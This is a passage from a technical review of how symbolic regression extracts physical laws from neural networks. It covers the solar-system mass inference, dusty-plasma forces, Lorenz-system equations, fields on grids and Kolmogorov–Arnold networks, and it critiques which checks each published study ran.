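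The usual reply is that every discovery starts with assumptions. Jespersen (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology*, points out that every learning algorithm has an inductive bias. Good assumptions reduce the amount of data needed, and wrong ones mislead, for instance when a network enforces a symmetry that the system doesn't have. In the Quanta Magazine interview *The Physicist Working to Build Science-Literate AI* (2025), Cranmer argues that physics depends on this kind of accumulated knowledge. A new theory has to agree with all earlier observations, while a machine learning model starts from scratch each time someone trains it. He sees symbolic rules as one way to carry that knowledge over.

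Both sides can be right, because assumptions determine the answer only if the data can't change it. In the 2020 experiments, the same architecture led to a 1/r law, an inverse-square law, a spring law or a force with a switch, depending on the simulation. The variables and operators weren't enough by themselves either. In the controlled comparison, the search recovered none of the four force laws, in either two or three dimensions, from networks with unrestricted messages.

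But in every one of those simulations, the force on each particle was the sum of pairwise forces, a structure built into the network. The experiments don't show what the procedure would return for a system without that structure. It might report a failure or return a neat pairwise formula that happens to fit reasonably well.

The halo example avoids part of the objection because there was no known formula to compare the result with. However, Cranmer and colleagues had calculated the target themselves, and its definition probably determined the formula's most striking feature.

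### Checks that separate the two

Several checks can help show how much of a formula came from the data. The published studies ran some of these checks, but rarely on the formulas that matter most here.

One check is to withhold a helpful variable and see whether the search can construct it. In the particle experiments, this would mean removing r but allowing square roots. If the search then built √(Δx² + Δy²), it would have found the distance rather than been given it. The 2020 paper does not include this test. The closest examples are the halo analysis without masses and the bacterial study by Ioannou and colleagues, in which the search no longer recovered two of the three equations when the growth rate was removed. Yao and colleagues also withheld variables when they modelled a property of strained crystals. They gave their network elementary features of the atoms and bonds but not the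 structural measurements designed by experts, and the procedure built useful descriptors from those features.

The opposite check is to include irrelevant variables in the search and see whether they appear in the formula. Cranmer and colleagues did this in effect, because both charges were always available to the search and its gravity formulas didn't include them.

A wrong-law control applies the same procedure to data generated by a different law. A researcher could simulate a force that depends on three bodies at once, which no sum over pairs can reproduce, and check whether the procedure still returns a simple pairwise law. If it does, a simple law recovered from real data is weak evidence. The 2020 paper includes no such control. For the halos, an easy version would be to recalculate the target with a smoothing radius of 10 units. If R fell by half, the sharp edge would have to come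 from the smoothing.

Jespersen recommends testing graph networks in a similar way, by varying the maximum distance between connected objects and looking at the whole curve of results. If the halo formula's edge is at 20 units, reducing this maximum from 50 to 25 should barely change the error, while reducing it to 15 should clearly increase the error.

Repeating the training with several random seeds would show whether a formula depends on the seed. Cranmer and colleagues report no repeated training runs for their formulas, although they did get the same halo formula from two networks, one trained on all the halos and one on 80% of them. Yao and colleagues used three seeds to search for the best network architecture for each task, but then continued with a single seed, so their results don't show how much the final formulas vary between seeds.

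The most convincing checks researchers have run are tests outside the training range. One is the test on dense halos. In another, Tan and colleagues tested a network with a formula inside it on 200 new trajectories of the chaotic Lorenz system, and its error was much lower than the original network's. The 2019 tests with extra bodies are less relevant because they measured how well the networks extrapolated, not how well the formulas did.

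The last check is a direct parametric fit, which needs neither a neural network nor a symbolic search. For gravity, a physicist could write down

aᵢ = K Σ mᵢ^α mⱼ^β rᵢⱼ^(−n) r̂ᵢⱼ

where r̂ᵢⱼ is the unit vector pointing from body i to body j, and fit K, α, β and n to the accelerations. This makes the same assumptions about pairs and sums as the graph network. If the fit gives α = 0, β = 1 and n = 2 with a small error, the network wasn't necessary for that problem. It would still be useful when nobody can guess a suitable family of formulas.

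None of the particle studies reports a fit like this. The NeurIPS decision on Cranmer and colleagues' paper included a request for a comparison with symbolic regression alone, and the published version contains the failed Eureqa run on six bodies. But Eureqa had to discover the sum over pairs as well as the force, so that run tests something different. Yao and colleagues compared their method with direct symbolic regression on all three of their datasets, using a fixed list of descriptors in place of the graph.

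For the halos, the hand-made formula is a direct fit of this kind, but it differs from the new formula in several ways. A researcher could give it an adjustable radius, then add a constant for each neighbour, and then move Mᵢ to the denominator, measuring the error after each step to see which change accounts for the improvement from 0.121 to 0.0882.

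## Working from measurements when some properties are unknown

In the particle simulations, the network's inputs included every mass and charge. Measurements rarely include these properties. A telescope records Jupiter's position but not its mass, and a camera filming charged dust doesn't record the charges. The network then has to learn each body's hidden property along with the law, and an error in one can cancel an error in the other. In Newton's theory, for example, doubling every mass and halving the gravitational constant leaves all the accelerations unchanged.

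### A mass for every body in the solar system

Lemos and colleagues faced this problem with 31 bodies: the Sun, the planets, and the 22 moons heavier than 10¹⁸ kg. They took positions and velocities from HORIZONS, NASA's online service for the motions of solar system bodies, at half-hour steps from January 1980 to January 2013. They calculated accelerations from the changes in velocity between steps. They trained on the first 30 years, about one orbit of Saturn, and kept the last three for validation.

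In the network, each body i has one trainable number vᵢ, which stays the same at every time step. For each of the 465 pairs, the edge model takes the two bodies' numbers and the displacement between them and outputs a single vector e. One body receives e and the other receives −e, as Newton's third law requires. The network adds up the vectors each body receives and divides the total by vᵢ, following the second law, so there is no node model to train.

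The third law is what makes vᵢ a mass. Within a pair, e adds e/vᵢ to one body's acceleration and −e/vⱼ to the other's, so the sizes of the two accelerations are in the ratio vⱼ : vᵢ. Under real gravity they are Gmⱼ/r² and Gmᵢ/r², in the ratio mⱼ : mᵢ. A network that gets both right for every pair must therefore have

vᵢ/vⱼ = mᵢ/mⱼ

Lemos and colleagues fixed the Sun's number at 1, so the others should come out in solar masses.

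Without the third law, the network could use a separate vector for each direction, and the numbers vᵢ could be almost anything. For instance, if vᵢ were the square of the mass, the edge model could output vᵢ√vⱼ/r², and dividing by vᵢ would still give the right acceleration. With the third law, the force formula also includes the receiver's mass, which was missing from the gravity formulas in the particle experiments.

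### Forces of very different sizes

The Sun's pull gives Neptune an acceleration about a hundred thousand times smaller than the one Jupiter gives its moon Io. With an ordinary squared error, a 1% error in Io's acceleration would count roughly ten billion times as much as a 1% error in Neptune's, so Neptune would have almost no effect on training. Lemos and colleagues therefore divided each squared error by the square of the true acceleration. They also converted displacements to spherical coordinates, took the logarithm of the distance, and had the edge model output the logarithm of the force, so that its weights didn't have to span such a wide range.

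The planets also move in nearly the same plane, and Uranus and Neptune don't complete an orbit in 30 years. A network could therefore learn a force that depends on direction because its training data covered so few directions. To prevent this, Lemos and colleagues randomly rotated the whole system in three dimensions at every training step. They also added random noise to the inputs to make the network more robust when it continues from its own slightly wrong predictions.

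Lemos and colleagues trained with ten random seeds and restarted any run that stopped with a validation loss above 0.5, since good runs ended near 0.05. The spread of masses across seeds gives a rough idea of the uncertainty, but they caution that it isn't a true error estimate, because it only shows where different runs got stuck.

The reported error in the predicted accelerations on the validation years is about 0.2%. This figure is an average of squared relative errors, so the typical error is the square root of 0.002, or about 4.5%. In the network's predictions of whole orbits, the paths of Venus and the Earth stayed close to the data at first but drifted away after several months.

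### The formula and the refitted masses

For the symbolic regression, Lemos and colleagues recorded the edge model's inputs and outputs for 500 random pairs of bodies at random times, none of them from the training data. They gave PySR the two learned masses, the displacement and the distance, and allowed only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, with a maximum complexity of 40. Of more than a hundred million formulas tested, the one with the highest score was

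F = −GM₁M₂r/r³

where r in the numerator is the displacement vector and G is a fitted constant, close to the real gravitational constant. The search actually fitted one component of the force at a time, and the other components gave similar results.

Lemos and colleagues compared this formula with five others that scored well and with a longer one. With only four operators available, each component of Newton's law takes 13 symbols, counting r³ as r × r × r. They report that a candidate with 17 symbols gave exactly the same orbits as one with 13, so the longer formula was probably Newton's law with an addition that did not affect the orbits. Only two of the formulas whose orbits they plotted contain masses. Newton's law gave the smallest orbit error, and its orbits were more accurate than those of the network it was derived from.

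Lemos and colleagues presumably rescaled the forces before the search, though they don't mention doing so. They describe the search's error as an ordinary mean squared error. With unscaled forces, this would give the Sun and Jupiter about forty times the weight of the next strongest pair, Jupiter and Io, and a random sample of 500 points would include the Sun and Jupiter about once. A search that depended on so few points could hardly have found how the force depends on mass.

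They then replaced the edge model with the formula and retrained the masses and G. The mean error in the masses fell from 9.1% to 1.6%.

The largest errors were for bodies that barely affect any others. A body's own mass cancels out of its acceleration under gravity, so it can be inferred only from the motion of its neighbours. Mercury and Venus have no moons, and Mars's moons were too small to include. Even at its closest, Venus pulls on the Earth only about 1/30,000 as hard as the Sun does, and the network's typical error was over a thousand times larger than that. Refitting with an exact formula helps because it removes most of this error, making the small pulls detectable. The correlation between the errors and each body's gravitational influence also strengthened after refitting, from −0.64 to −0.87 on a logarithmic scale.

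Lemos and colleagues trained and plotted the logarithms of the masses, and they don't say whether their percentage errors refer to the masses or to the logarithms. For Venus, an error of 9.1% in the logarithm would make the mass wrong by a factor of about three, and an error of 1.6% would make it wrong by about 23%. The logarithmic reading seems more plausible for the network's first estimates, because Venus affects everything else so weakly.

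Over the three validation years, orbits computed from the formula and the refitted masses were as accurate as those computed from Newton's law and the accepted masses.

### Are ephemerides observations?

Lemos and colleagues use computed positions of 31 bodies, every half hour for 33 years, though they call these data real observations, in contrast to the simulations of earlier work. HORIZONS supplies the positions in tables called ephemerides. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory produces these tables by integrating equations of motion, essentially Newton's law with small corrections such as those from general relativity. It adjusts the starting positions, masses and other constants until the computed motions agree with telescope, radar and spacecraft data.

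So the network learned from the output of a gravitational model. Recovering Newton's law from that output shows that the procedure can find the law that generated the data, as the simulations also showed. The check on the masses is also partly circular, because the accepted masses largely come from this kind of fit.

The computed orbits match the real ones extremely well, so a law that reproduces them is a good description of the solar system. But they can't provide evidence against the model used to compute them. If some moon had a small motion that Newtonian gravity couldn't explain, the ephemeris would smooth it out or absorb it into an estimated mass, and it would be missing from the network's training data.

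The data also lack the noise of real observations. Lemos and colleagues describe them as noisy, but apart from the noise added in training, most of the error probably comes from processing. Saturn's moon Mimas, for example, moves about 8 degrees around its orbit in each half-hour step, so the change in velocity over a step gives only an approximate acceleration. A harder test would start from the original records of angles and radar echoes. Researchers would then have to model the observing station on a rotating Earth as well as the planets.

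The study remains harder than the earlier simulations in other ways. The masses were hidden and ranged over more than eleven powers of ten, and the bodies followed one history instead of thousands of random ones. The study also left out real sources of gravity, including large asteroids, but their pulls are far too weak to matter at the network's level of accuracy.

### Forces that break the third law

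*Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas* (Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues, 2025) used measurements from a laboratory at Emory University. Charged plastic spheres, about a hundredth of a millimetre wide, floated above an electrode in thin, ionised argon. A scanning sheet of laser light and a high-speed camera recorded each sphere's position in three dimensions 200 times a second. The five experiments had between 9 and 18 spheres. Smaller groups tended to settle into a rotating crystal, where the distances between spheres stay fixed, so the data would show little about how the force between them changes with distance.

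The spheres are negatively charged and repel each other, but ions streaming down past each one leave a wake of positive charge below it. A particle lower down can be attracted to the wake of a particle above, with no matching pull on the upper particle. The forces within a pair therefore aren't equal and opposite. Newton's third law still holds overall, since the ions carry the missing momentum, but the camera doesn't record the ions. The solar system network could not have represented such forces, because it assigns every pair a single vector and its negative.

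Yu and colleagues instead described the horizontal acceleration of particle i as a sum of three terms:

aᵢ = Σ fᵢⱼρ̂ᵢⱼ + fᵢᵉⁿᵛ − γᵢuᵢ

Here fᵢⱼ is the force from particle j divided by the mass of particle i, ρ̂ᵢⱼ is the horizontal unit vector between them, fᵢᵉⁿᵛ is the effect of the surroundings, uᵢ is the horizontal velocity, and γᵢ is a drag coefficient. Each of the three unknown functions has its own neural network, and the three networks are trained together.

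The particles' masses were unknown, so Yu and colleagues used average height to tell the particles apart, because heavier particles float lower. The interaction network receives the horizontal distance between two particles and the current and average height of each. The network for the surroundings receives one particle's position and average height, and the drag network receives only the average height. Giving the networks different inputs made it harder for one of them to learn another's force.

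### Accelerations from a shaky record

Small errors in position become large errors in acceleration. In a simulation of the experiment, Yu and colleagues randomly shifted each position by about 0.005 mm to mimic tracking errors. At 200 frames a second, computing an acceleration from three successive positions would turn this into a random error of about 490 mm/s². In the same simulation, two small particles half a millimetre apart accelerate each other by only about 280 mm/s².

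Yu and colleagues avoided differentiating the data by using what mathematicians call the weak form of the equation. They multiply both sides by a smooth function w that fades to zero at the ends of a short time window, and then integrate. Their example, for a window from −1 to 1, is w = (1 − t²)². Both w and its slope are zero at the ends, so integrating by parts twice gives

∫ẍw dt = ∫xẅ dt

where each dot means a derivative with respect to time. On the right, the derivatives fall on w, whose second derivative is exactly 12t² − 4. The measured positions only have to be weighted and added up, which averages out much of their error. Yu and colleagues say that this step improved the fit dramatically and that the method wouldn't have worked without it. The bacterial study by Ioannou and colleagues, which computed slopes directly from noisy points, shows what can happen otherwise.

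The averaging blurs fast motion. The particles bob up and down about 25 times a second, too fast for the time window, so Yu and colleagues could infer only the horizontal forces.

The researchers divided each recording into ten consecutive parts and trained ten models, each tested on the part left out of its training. The average R² on unseen data was between 0.9912 and 0.9963 across the five experiments, which corresponds to a typical error of 6% to 9% in the acceleration. They point out that a high score shows only that the three terms add up to the right total. A model could still attribute part of the repulsion between particles to the surroundings.

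### Weighing the particles twice

To test the separate terms, Yu and colleagues estimated every particle's mass in two ways.

One estimate of mass comes from the interaction network. When two particles are at equal heights, the wakes affect both equally, so theory predicts equal and opposite forces, and the sizes of the accelerations should differ only by the ratio of the masses. In one example, multiplying one acceleration curve by 2.6 made it match the other at all distances, so one particle was 2.6 times as heavy as the other. The same reasoning gave the solar system network its masses, but Yu and colleagues applied it after training, and only where they had a physical reason to, so the matching curves are evidence that the network had learned a real force.

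The other estimate comes from drag. For these spheres in argon, a standard law gives the drag coefficient as γ = 12.2P/d, where γ is per second, P is the pressure in pascals and d is the diameter in micrometres. The drag coefficient therefore gives the diameter, which, together with the density of the plastic, gives the mass.

The two estimates agreed with each other and with the sizes measured under a microscope. This required an accurate drag network, because mass is proportional to the cube of diameter, so a 5% error in γ becomes an error of about 15% in the mass. The estimates aren't completely independent, since both depend on average height and the three networks were trained together on the same accelerations. The interaction estimate also gives only relative masses, because dividing all the masses by four and all the charges by two leaves the forces per unit mass unchanged. Yu and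 colleagues set the scale with the manufacturer's figure for one group of particles, so the comparison mainly tests the relative masses.

The learned forces were also asymmetric, as expected. For two nearly identical particles at heights of 0.15 and 0.30 mm, the force at the shortest distance was about twice as large on the upper particle as on the lower one. When the heights were 0.05 and 0.35 mm, the lower particle was attracted instead of repelled.

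### A new law or a new measurement?

Emory University's *AI Reveals Unexpected New Physics in Dusty Plasma* (2025) describes the study as one of the few that have used AI to discover new physical laws. The paper won a Cozzarelli Prize, which the journal PNAS awards to six research teams a year (Emory University, *Emory scientists receive Cozzarelli Prize for discovery of new physics*, 2026).

Yu and colleagues did not search for a new formula, however. For particles at equal heights, they fitted the network's output to the screened Coulomb force, a standard approximation:

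mᵢfᵢⱼ = (A/ρ)(1/ρ + 1/λ)e^(−ρ/λ)

Here ρ is the horizontal distance, A depends on the two charges, and λ is the screening length, the distance over which the plasma weakens the force. The fitted λ was almost three times as long for a pair of large particles as for a pair of small ones, although λ is usually assumed to depend only on the plasma. In the experiments, charge grew as mass to a power between 0.30 and 0.80, and the power increased with gas pressure. The simplest theory predicts a power of 1/3.

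The study therefore measured known quantities, and its results contradict common assumptions about them. The neural networks made the measurement possible by separating forces that act together and by treating each particle individually. Yu and colleagues note that earlier graph networks applied to experimental data assumed identical particles and learned an average force. The results are a real discovery, but physicists still have no compact formula for the force with wakes included.

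Yu and colleagues acknowledge that λ is difficult to interpret. The screened Coulomb curve deviates visibly and systematically from the network's output, and the parameters of an approximate formula may not measure what their names suggest. In the simulation, the plasma's true screening length was 0.80 mm, but fits to the learned forces gave 0.48 to 0.52 mm because of the wakes. The fitted charges were 5% to 10% too low.

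The same simulation also supports their main claim. Every simulated pair had the same true screening length, and the fitted values hardly varied with particle size, so the method doesn't produce the experiment's threefold variation by itself. But the simulated wakes all carried the same fraction of their particle's charge. If real wakes change with particle size in some other way, the fitted λ could vary even though the plasma's own screening length does not.

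In an earlier conference talk, *Infer force laws in many-body dusty plasma systems*, Yu, Burton and colleagues announced a new scaling law in which charge grows as mass to the power 0.74. After more data came in, the published paper replaced that exponent with a range that depends on pressure. When a formula is recovered under a single set of conditions, a quantity that appears constant can easily vary under others.

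### Hidden charges and missing particles

Simulations are useful here because researchers can hide properties from the model and then check its answers against the true values. In *Decomposing heterogeneous dynamical systems with graph neural networks* (Allier, Schneider and colleagues, 2024), every particle has a label of two trainable numbers with no assigned meaning. The edge model takes the labels, distance and displacement as inputs. In the gravity and charge simulations, its two-component messages are summed directly to give each particle's acceleration, so no node model can rotate or rescale them.

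In one simulation, 960 particles with 16 different masses attracted each other according to an inverse-square law. Allier and colleagues used PySR to find a formula for each particle's learned force as a function of distance. Each formula was a constant divided by the square of the distance, and the constant was the particle's mass. A linear fit of these constants against the true masses had a slope of 1.01 and an R² of 1.00. The method worked equally well in another simulation, where the masses varied continuously, apart from one outlier.

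This search is easier than the one in the solar system study because PySR only had to find how the force depends on distance. The dependence on mass came from comparing curves.

With electric charges, the force depends on both particles' hidden properties. The charges in the simulation were −1, 1 and 2, which give five products: −2, −1, 1, 2 and 4. PySR recovered the inverse-square law and a constant for each product, and Allier and colleagues then solved for charges that would produce those constants. They recovered the correct values to within about 0.02. Forces alone can't determine the overall sign, since reversing every charge leaves all the products unchanged. They had to double the width of the edge model's layers, from 128 to 256 units, to get this result. If the narrower network had failed to learn the force well enough, that could have been mistaken for a failure of the search.

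The learned forces were more accurate than the predicted motion. In both simulations, small errors built up until individual particles were far from their correct positions, but the learned forces still followed the right power law.

Allier and colleagues multiplied the target accelerations by random factors, and the results held up until the factors varied by about 40% for gravity and 30% for charges. But this noise is mild, because it leaves the positions exact and averages out over many examples. Tracking errors like those in the dusty plasma also affect the distances.

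Missing particles harmed the results much more. In a simulation with three types of particle that attract or repel each other, the network sorted the particles into types with an accuracy of 1.00. Removing 10% of the particles from the data reduced this to 0.67 and made the error in the learned forces ten times as large. A hidden particle still exerts force on its neighbours, and the network can only attribute that force to particles it has data on. More data of the same kind doesn't average out the resulting error. Adding "ghost" particles during training restored the accuracy to 0.98 with 30% of the particles missing, which was about the largest share the method could handle. Ghost particles made no notable difference for gravity or charges, although the recovered exponent of the gravitational law was still accurate.

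The search also failed on a simulation of flocking, in which each particle is attracted to its neighbours, matches their velocity and avoids getting too close. The true rule for one type of particle needs only about 15 symbols:

cΔx + aΔv − sΔx/d²

where Δx and Δv are the differences in position and velocity, d is the distance, and c, a and s are constants. Symbolic regression did not find it. When Allier and colleagues supplied the form themselves, an ordinary fit to the learned forces recovered almost all the constants, so the information was in the network.

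### How the three studies compare

| | Solar system (Lemos and colleagues) | Dusty plasma (Yu and colleagues) | Gravity and charges (Allier and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | computed orbits fitted to observations | tracked particles in a laboratory | simulations |
| Assumed | pairwise forces that add up; Newton's second and third laws | pairwise forces that add up; drag proportional to velocity; average height indicates size | pairwise forces that add up, within a limited range |
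| Learned | one force function and 30 masses | interaction, surroundings and drag | one force function and a two-number label per particle |
| Source of the formula | open search | known formula | open search on separate curves |
| Main checks | accepted masses; three later years of orbits | unseen parts of each recording; two mass estimates; a simulation | true laws, masses and charges |

The study that used real measurements did not run an open search, and both studies that ran one used data generated by the laws they recovered. An open search on real measurements is now possible because Yu and colleagues have published their recordings and code. For particles at equal heights, symbolic regression would only need to fit a curve against distance for each pair, as in the gravity simulation, and its error could be compared with that of the screened Coulomb formula. A formula for the full force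 would be harder to find because it would need both heights as variables and masses in place of the average heights, and the experiments contain at most 18 particles for learning how the force depends on mass. A fair test would then be to use the formula to predict a new experiment with particle sizes and a gas pressure that were not used in the fit.

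## Applying the method beyond interacting particles

Particles, planets and halos are separate bodies, so it is clear what an edge model should compute. Other systems aren't divided this way. For example, ten sensors may record mixtures of three underlying quantities, and a temperature field has a value at every point in space. For such systems, researchers have to find another part of the network that a short formula might describe.

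### Three quantities behind ten measurements

The Lorenz system is a simplified model of convection with three variables:

dX/dt = 10(Y − X)

dY/dt = X(28 − Z) − Y

dZ/dt = XY − 2.7Z

Its motion is chaotic, so two trajectories that start close together soon move far apart. Tan and colleagues simulated one trajectory of 160,000 steps and used the first half for training and the second for testing. At every step they multiplied the three variables, X, Y and Z, by a fixed random matrix to get ten numbers. The network received only those ten numbers and had to predict their rates of change.

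An encoder, a single linear layer, turns the ten numbers into three. A small network with two hidden layers of 64 units then predicts how fast those three numbers change, and a decoder converts the three rates back into ten. The decoder has no weights because it reverses the encoder. Since the encoder and decoder are both linear, the small network between them must account for all the nonlinear dynamics. That network is the component to fit, and its three coordinates take the place of the message. As with a bottleneck, the researchers chose the number three in advance.

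They allowed PySR only addition, subtraction and multiplication. With a, b and c for the learned coordinates, it returned

da/dt = (11.59 − 0.14c)(c − a) + (0.82b + 4.16)(0.61a + b + 0.50c + 7.09) − 34.48

db/dt = −a(0.34b + 4.46) − (b + 0.53)(0.01c² − 16.31) + 8.72c

dc/dt = (a − c + 48.96 + 0.04b(b + c))(18.03 − 0.18a) − (11.46 − 0.86c)b − 884.58

These equations are much longer than Lorenz's, partly because the encoder can output any three independent mixtures of X, Y and Z and predict equally well. Suppose a = X + Z and b = X − Z. Then the product XZ becomes (a² − b²)/4, so one term becomes two. Each equation can have up to ten terms: a constant, three linear terms, and six squares and products. The three equations can therefore have thirty terms in total, compared with seven in the original equations.

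But mixing can't explain the cubic terms, bc² in the second equation and ab² in the third, because substituting linear mixtures into a quadratic expression always gives another quadratic expression. Tan and colleagues also cite the network's imperfect fit as a cause, and the cubic terms must come from that or from the search.

The first equation has no cubic terms, but it fails a stricter test. Lorenz's only nonlinear terms, XZ and XY, share the factor X, so after any linear mixing, the quadratic terms in each equation must still add up to a product of two linear expressions. Given the other coefficients in the first equation, the coefficient of bc would have to be about −0.27, but it is 0.41.

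The equations still predict well. On the second half of the trajectory, the mean squared error was 8.2 for the original network and 15.7 with the formulas in place. Tan and colleagues then retrained the encoder with the formulas fixed, which reduced the error to 12.7. All three errors are below 0.2% of the variance of the rates, which is about 8,600.

On 200 new trajectories with random starting points, the order reversed, and both versions with formulas had much lower average errors than the network. Tan and colleagues give this result only as a plot, with a second plot that leaves out the network so that readers can tell the other two curves apart.

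They suggest that the network overfitted the single trajectory and learned piecewise rules. However, it did just as well on the second half of that trajectory as on the first, so it hadn't simply memorised its training data. More likely, the problem is that a long Lorenz trajectory stays on a thin, two-lobed surface called an attractor, while random starting points usually lie off it. A ReLU network extrapolates linearly far from its training data, but the true rates are quadratic, so a low-order polynomial is more likely to be roughly right there.

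The task was also easier than it may seem, because the ten channels were exact linear mixtures with no noise. Standard linear algebra could have found three suitable coordinates without any training. Since the data also included the rates of change, a least-squares fit of the ten possible terms of degree two or less would then have given Lorenz's equations exactly, up to a linear change of coordinates. Tan and colleagues don't report such a fit, but they compare their design with the SINDy autoencoder. That earlier method allows a nonlinear encoder but builds its equations from a list of terms chosen in advance.

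### Fields on a grid

A graph network can represent a field by treating each grid point as a node and connecting it to its neighbours. In the simplest case, the message would then be a difference between two values. On a line of points with spacing h, the second derivative of a field u is approximately

((u_left − u) + (u_right − u))/h²

If each message is the neighbour's value minus the point's own value, the summed messages are proportional to the second derivative. To simulate heat spreading along a rod, the node model would only have to add a small multiple of that sum to u.

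*Symbolic Graph Networks* tests this approach on three simulated systems, each on a 32 × 32 grid over 100 time steps, with up to 10% random noise. The procedure smooths the data before training the graph network. Besides the messages, the node formula can use the point's coordinates, the time and estimates of the field's gradients. These extra variables strongly affected what the search found.

The wave data contained a single standing wave, sin(πx) sin(πy) cos(πt). With 0.2% noise, the search returned this expression, with 3.1416 for each π and a mean squared error of 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰. With no noise, two of the constants came out as 3.08 and 3.10 and the error was 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, so chance seems to affect the result more than small amounts of noise do. At 10% noise, the formula no longer contained x.

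Even the perfect formula is a solution of the wave equation, not the equation itself, and would be wrong for a wave with any other shape. It also contains no messages, so the edge model contributed nothing to it.

The data couldn't have revealed the law in any case. The simulated wave equation is

∂²u/∂t² = 0.5(∂²u/∂x² + ∂²u/∂y²)

but for this particular wave, the expression in brackets equals −2π²u everywhere. The equation ∂²u/∂t² = −π²u therefore fits just as well, although it involves no neighbouring points. The paper faults a competing method, PDE-Net 2.0, for finding nearly this equation. Adding a second wave with a different shape would have shown which of the two equations is right.

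In *Symbolic Recovery of PDEs from Measurement Data*, Morina, Scholl and Holler (2026) study networks that combine ratios of polynomials with chosen functions such as sines. If such a network can express a valid law, their method recovers one that agrees with the data as the measurements become complete and free of noise. To guarantee that this is the true law, they must also assume that only one law fits. They also cite a recent result that a system's equations can generally be discovered from data only if the system is chaotic, which is true of the Lorenz system but not of a standing wave.

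The fluid experiment has the same weakness. Its data come from the Taylor–Green vortex, a pattern of swirls that keeps its shape while viscosity slows it down, so every time step multiplies all the velocities by about 0.99005. With 0.1% noise, the search found a multiplier of 0.99006 for the horizontal velocity, plus a tiny correction from the messages. The implied loss of speed per step is correct to within 0.1%. But pressure and the transport of the fluid by its own motion cancel in this vortex, so the rule includes neither and would fail for almost any other flow.

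At 1% noise, one message in that experiment does have the ideal form, −0.079 times the difference between the two points' velocities. But the node formula gives it so little weight that the multiplier still produces almost all of the decay.

The third system is a packet that drifts across the grid while slowly spreading out:

∂u/∂t = −0.18 ∂u/∂x − 0.09 ∂u/∂y + 0.002(∂²u/∂x² + ∂²u/∂y²)

With 0.5% noise, the search returned

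u_new = u − 0.004(∂u/∂x + 0.51 ∂u/∂y − u)

The ratio between the two gradients should be 0.5, so the direction of drift is right. If the 100 steps cover about two units of time, as the plots suggest, the speed is about right too. The spreading term is missing. At 10% noise, the formula lost ∂u/∂y and gained a term with sin(u/0.02), which has no physical meaning.

Unlike the true equation, the formula also makes the packet grow by 0.4% per step. This may be due to an error in the data, because the paper's expression for the packet keeps the peak at the same height as the packet widens, when spreading should lower it. A packet that follows this expression satisfies the equation only if a growth term is added, with a rate that falls from 0.4 to about 0.22 per unit of time. The recovered formula implies a rate of about 0.2. If the data came from that expression, a growth term belongs in the recovered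 formula and also in the PDE-Net 2.0 result, where the paper dismisses a similar term as an artefact.

Searching for a solution instead of a law can be useful if researchers do so deliberately. Tan and colleagues trained physics-informed networks, which pay a penalty during training when they violate a known equation, on only ten data points per system. They then fitted a formula to the whole network. For heat in a rod, they recovered the exact solution,

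u = e^(−0.2π²t) sin(πx)

and they also recovered the solutions for a travelling wave and a damped oscillator. The network in between helped because it could generate as many extra data points as the search needed. The governing equations were part of the training, so these experiments test whether the method can solve a known law, not whether it can discover one.

### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

Ziming Liu and colleagues introduced Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, or KANs, in 2024. In a KAN, each connection between two units, also called an edge, applies its own learned function of one variable instead of multiplying by a weight, and each unit adds up the results:

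y = φ₁(x₁) + φ₂(x₂) + …

The name refers to a theorem by Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold. It states that any continuous function of several variables on a bounded region can be built from functions of one variable and addition. Each φ usually starts as a spline, a flexible curve made of polynomial pieces. Some later versions also have units that multiply.

In a Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN), the edge function takes the place of the message. It has only one input, so it is easy to plot, and the researcher doesn't have to decide beforehand which part of the network represents which quantity. *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues, 2026) gives the example target y = sin(x₁) + x₂². Suppose the KAN has two inputs, five hidden units and one output, and therefore fifteen edges.

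1. **Train with a sparsity penalty.** The penalty is proportional to the average absolute size of each edge function. A second term favours a few large functions over many small ones. Most of the fifteen functions shrink towards zero.
2. **Prune.** The program removes hidden units whose incoming or outgoing functions are all very small, then trains the rest again. Ideally one hidden unit remains, with three edges.
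3. **Replace each edge.** The program samples points from each remaining curve and fits a·g(bx + c) + d to them for every function g on a list. The best fits should be a sine for x₁, a square for x₂, and a straight line for the edge to the output.
4. **Refit the constants.** A final round of training adjusts all the constants together.

The hidden unit might actually compute 2 sin(x₁) + 2x₂² + 3, and the last edge would then subtract 3 and halve the result. The unit's scale and offset can vary harmlessly, as they can for messages.

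### How reliable is the replacement step?

Several named functions can fit the same curve, which complicates replacing an edge. For x between −1 and 1, the expression 200(1 − cos(0.1x)) differs from x² by less than 0.001. A trained spline could easily have larger errors, so the program may choose the cosine for the x₂ edge. The prediction would hardly change within that range, but at x = 30 the cosine version gives about 398 instead of 900.

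Sovrano and colleagues tested the usual procedure on ten equations from the AI Feynman set, using a list of 25 functions. For the kinetic energy ½m(u² + v² + w²), the mean squared error averaged 1,310 over three random seeds, with a standard deviation of 2,210. With only three runs, a standard deviation so much larger than the mean implies that a single bad run caused nearly all of the error.

Their alternative puts one candidate function from the list on an edge, trains the whole network for 100 steps, measures the error and then restores the original weights. After trying the whole list, it keeps the function with the lowest error. For the kinetic energy, this reduced the average error to 0.74.

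They also varied the network's width, the penalty and the number of pruning rounds. For the friction law F = μN, which multiplies two numbers, the usual procedure had a median error of 9.49. The best version of their method, which also replaced the splines with bell-shaped functions, had a median error of 0.021. Testing candidates inside the network gave the lowest median error for seven of the ten equations. For the other three, fitting each edge separately in a network with bell-shaped functions worked best.

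Trying all 25 candidates takes 2,500 training steps per edge, while each stage of the original training takes 200. The comparison doesn't correct for this extra computing. Sovrano and colleagues also turned off the usual procedure's optional preference for simple functions, which might have settled near-ties such as the one between the square and the cosine. They argue that such preferences depend on arbitrary complexity scores. Because they measure prediction error, their results don't show how often either procedure found the correct equation.

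*Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (Bagrow and Bongard, 2025) measures symbolic fidelity, the share of active edges that a short formula fits to within a set tolerance. On the target sin(x)/x, a standard KAN with a multiplying unit predicted accurately but scored 0%, probably because a product can be split in many ways. If one edge computes k(x) sin(x) and another computes 1/(x·k(x)), their product is correct for any function k that is never zero, so neither edge needs to have a short formula.

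Bagrow and Bongard's own networks, called S2KANs, include the named functions from the start of training. Each edge is a sum of candidate terms, including a spline, and each term has a switch. Every open switch adds to the training loss, so a term stays only if it improves the predictions enough. The table compares the two kinds of KAN on four real datasets. An edge counts as readable here only if a single named function fits it with an R² of at least 0.9999.

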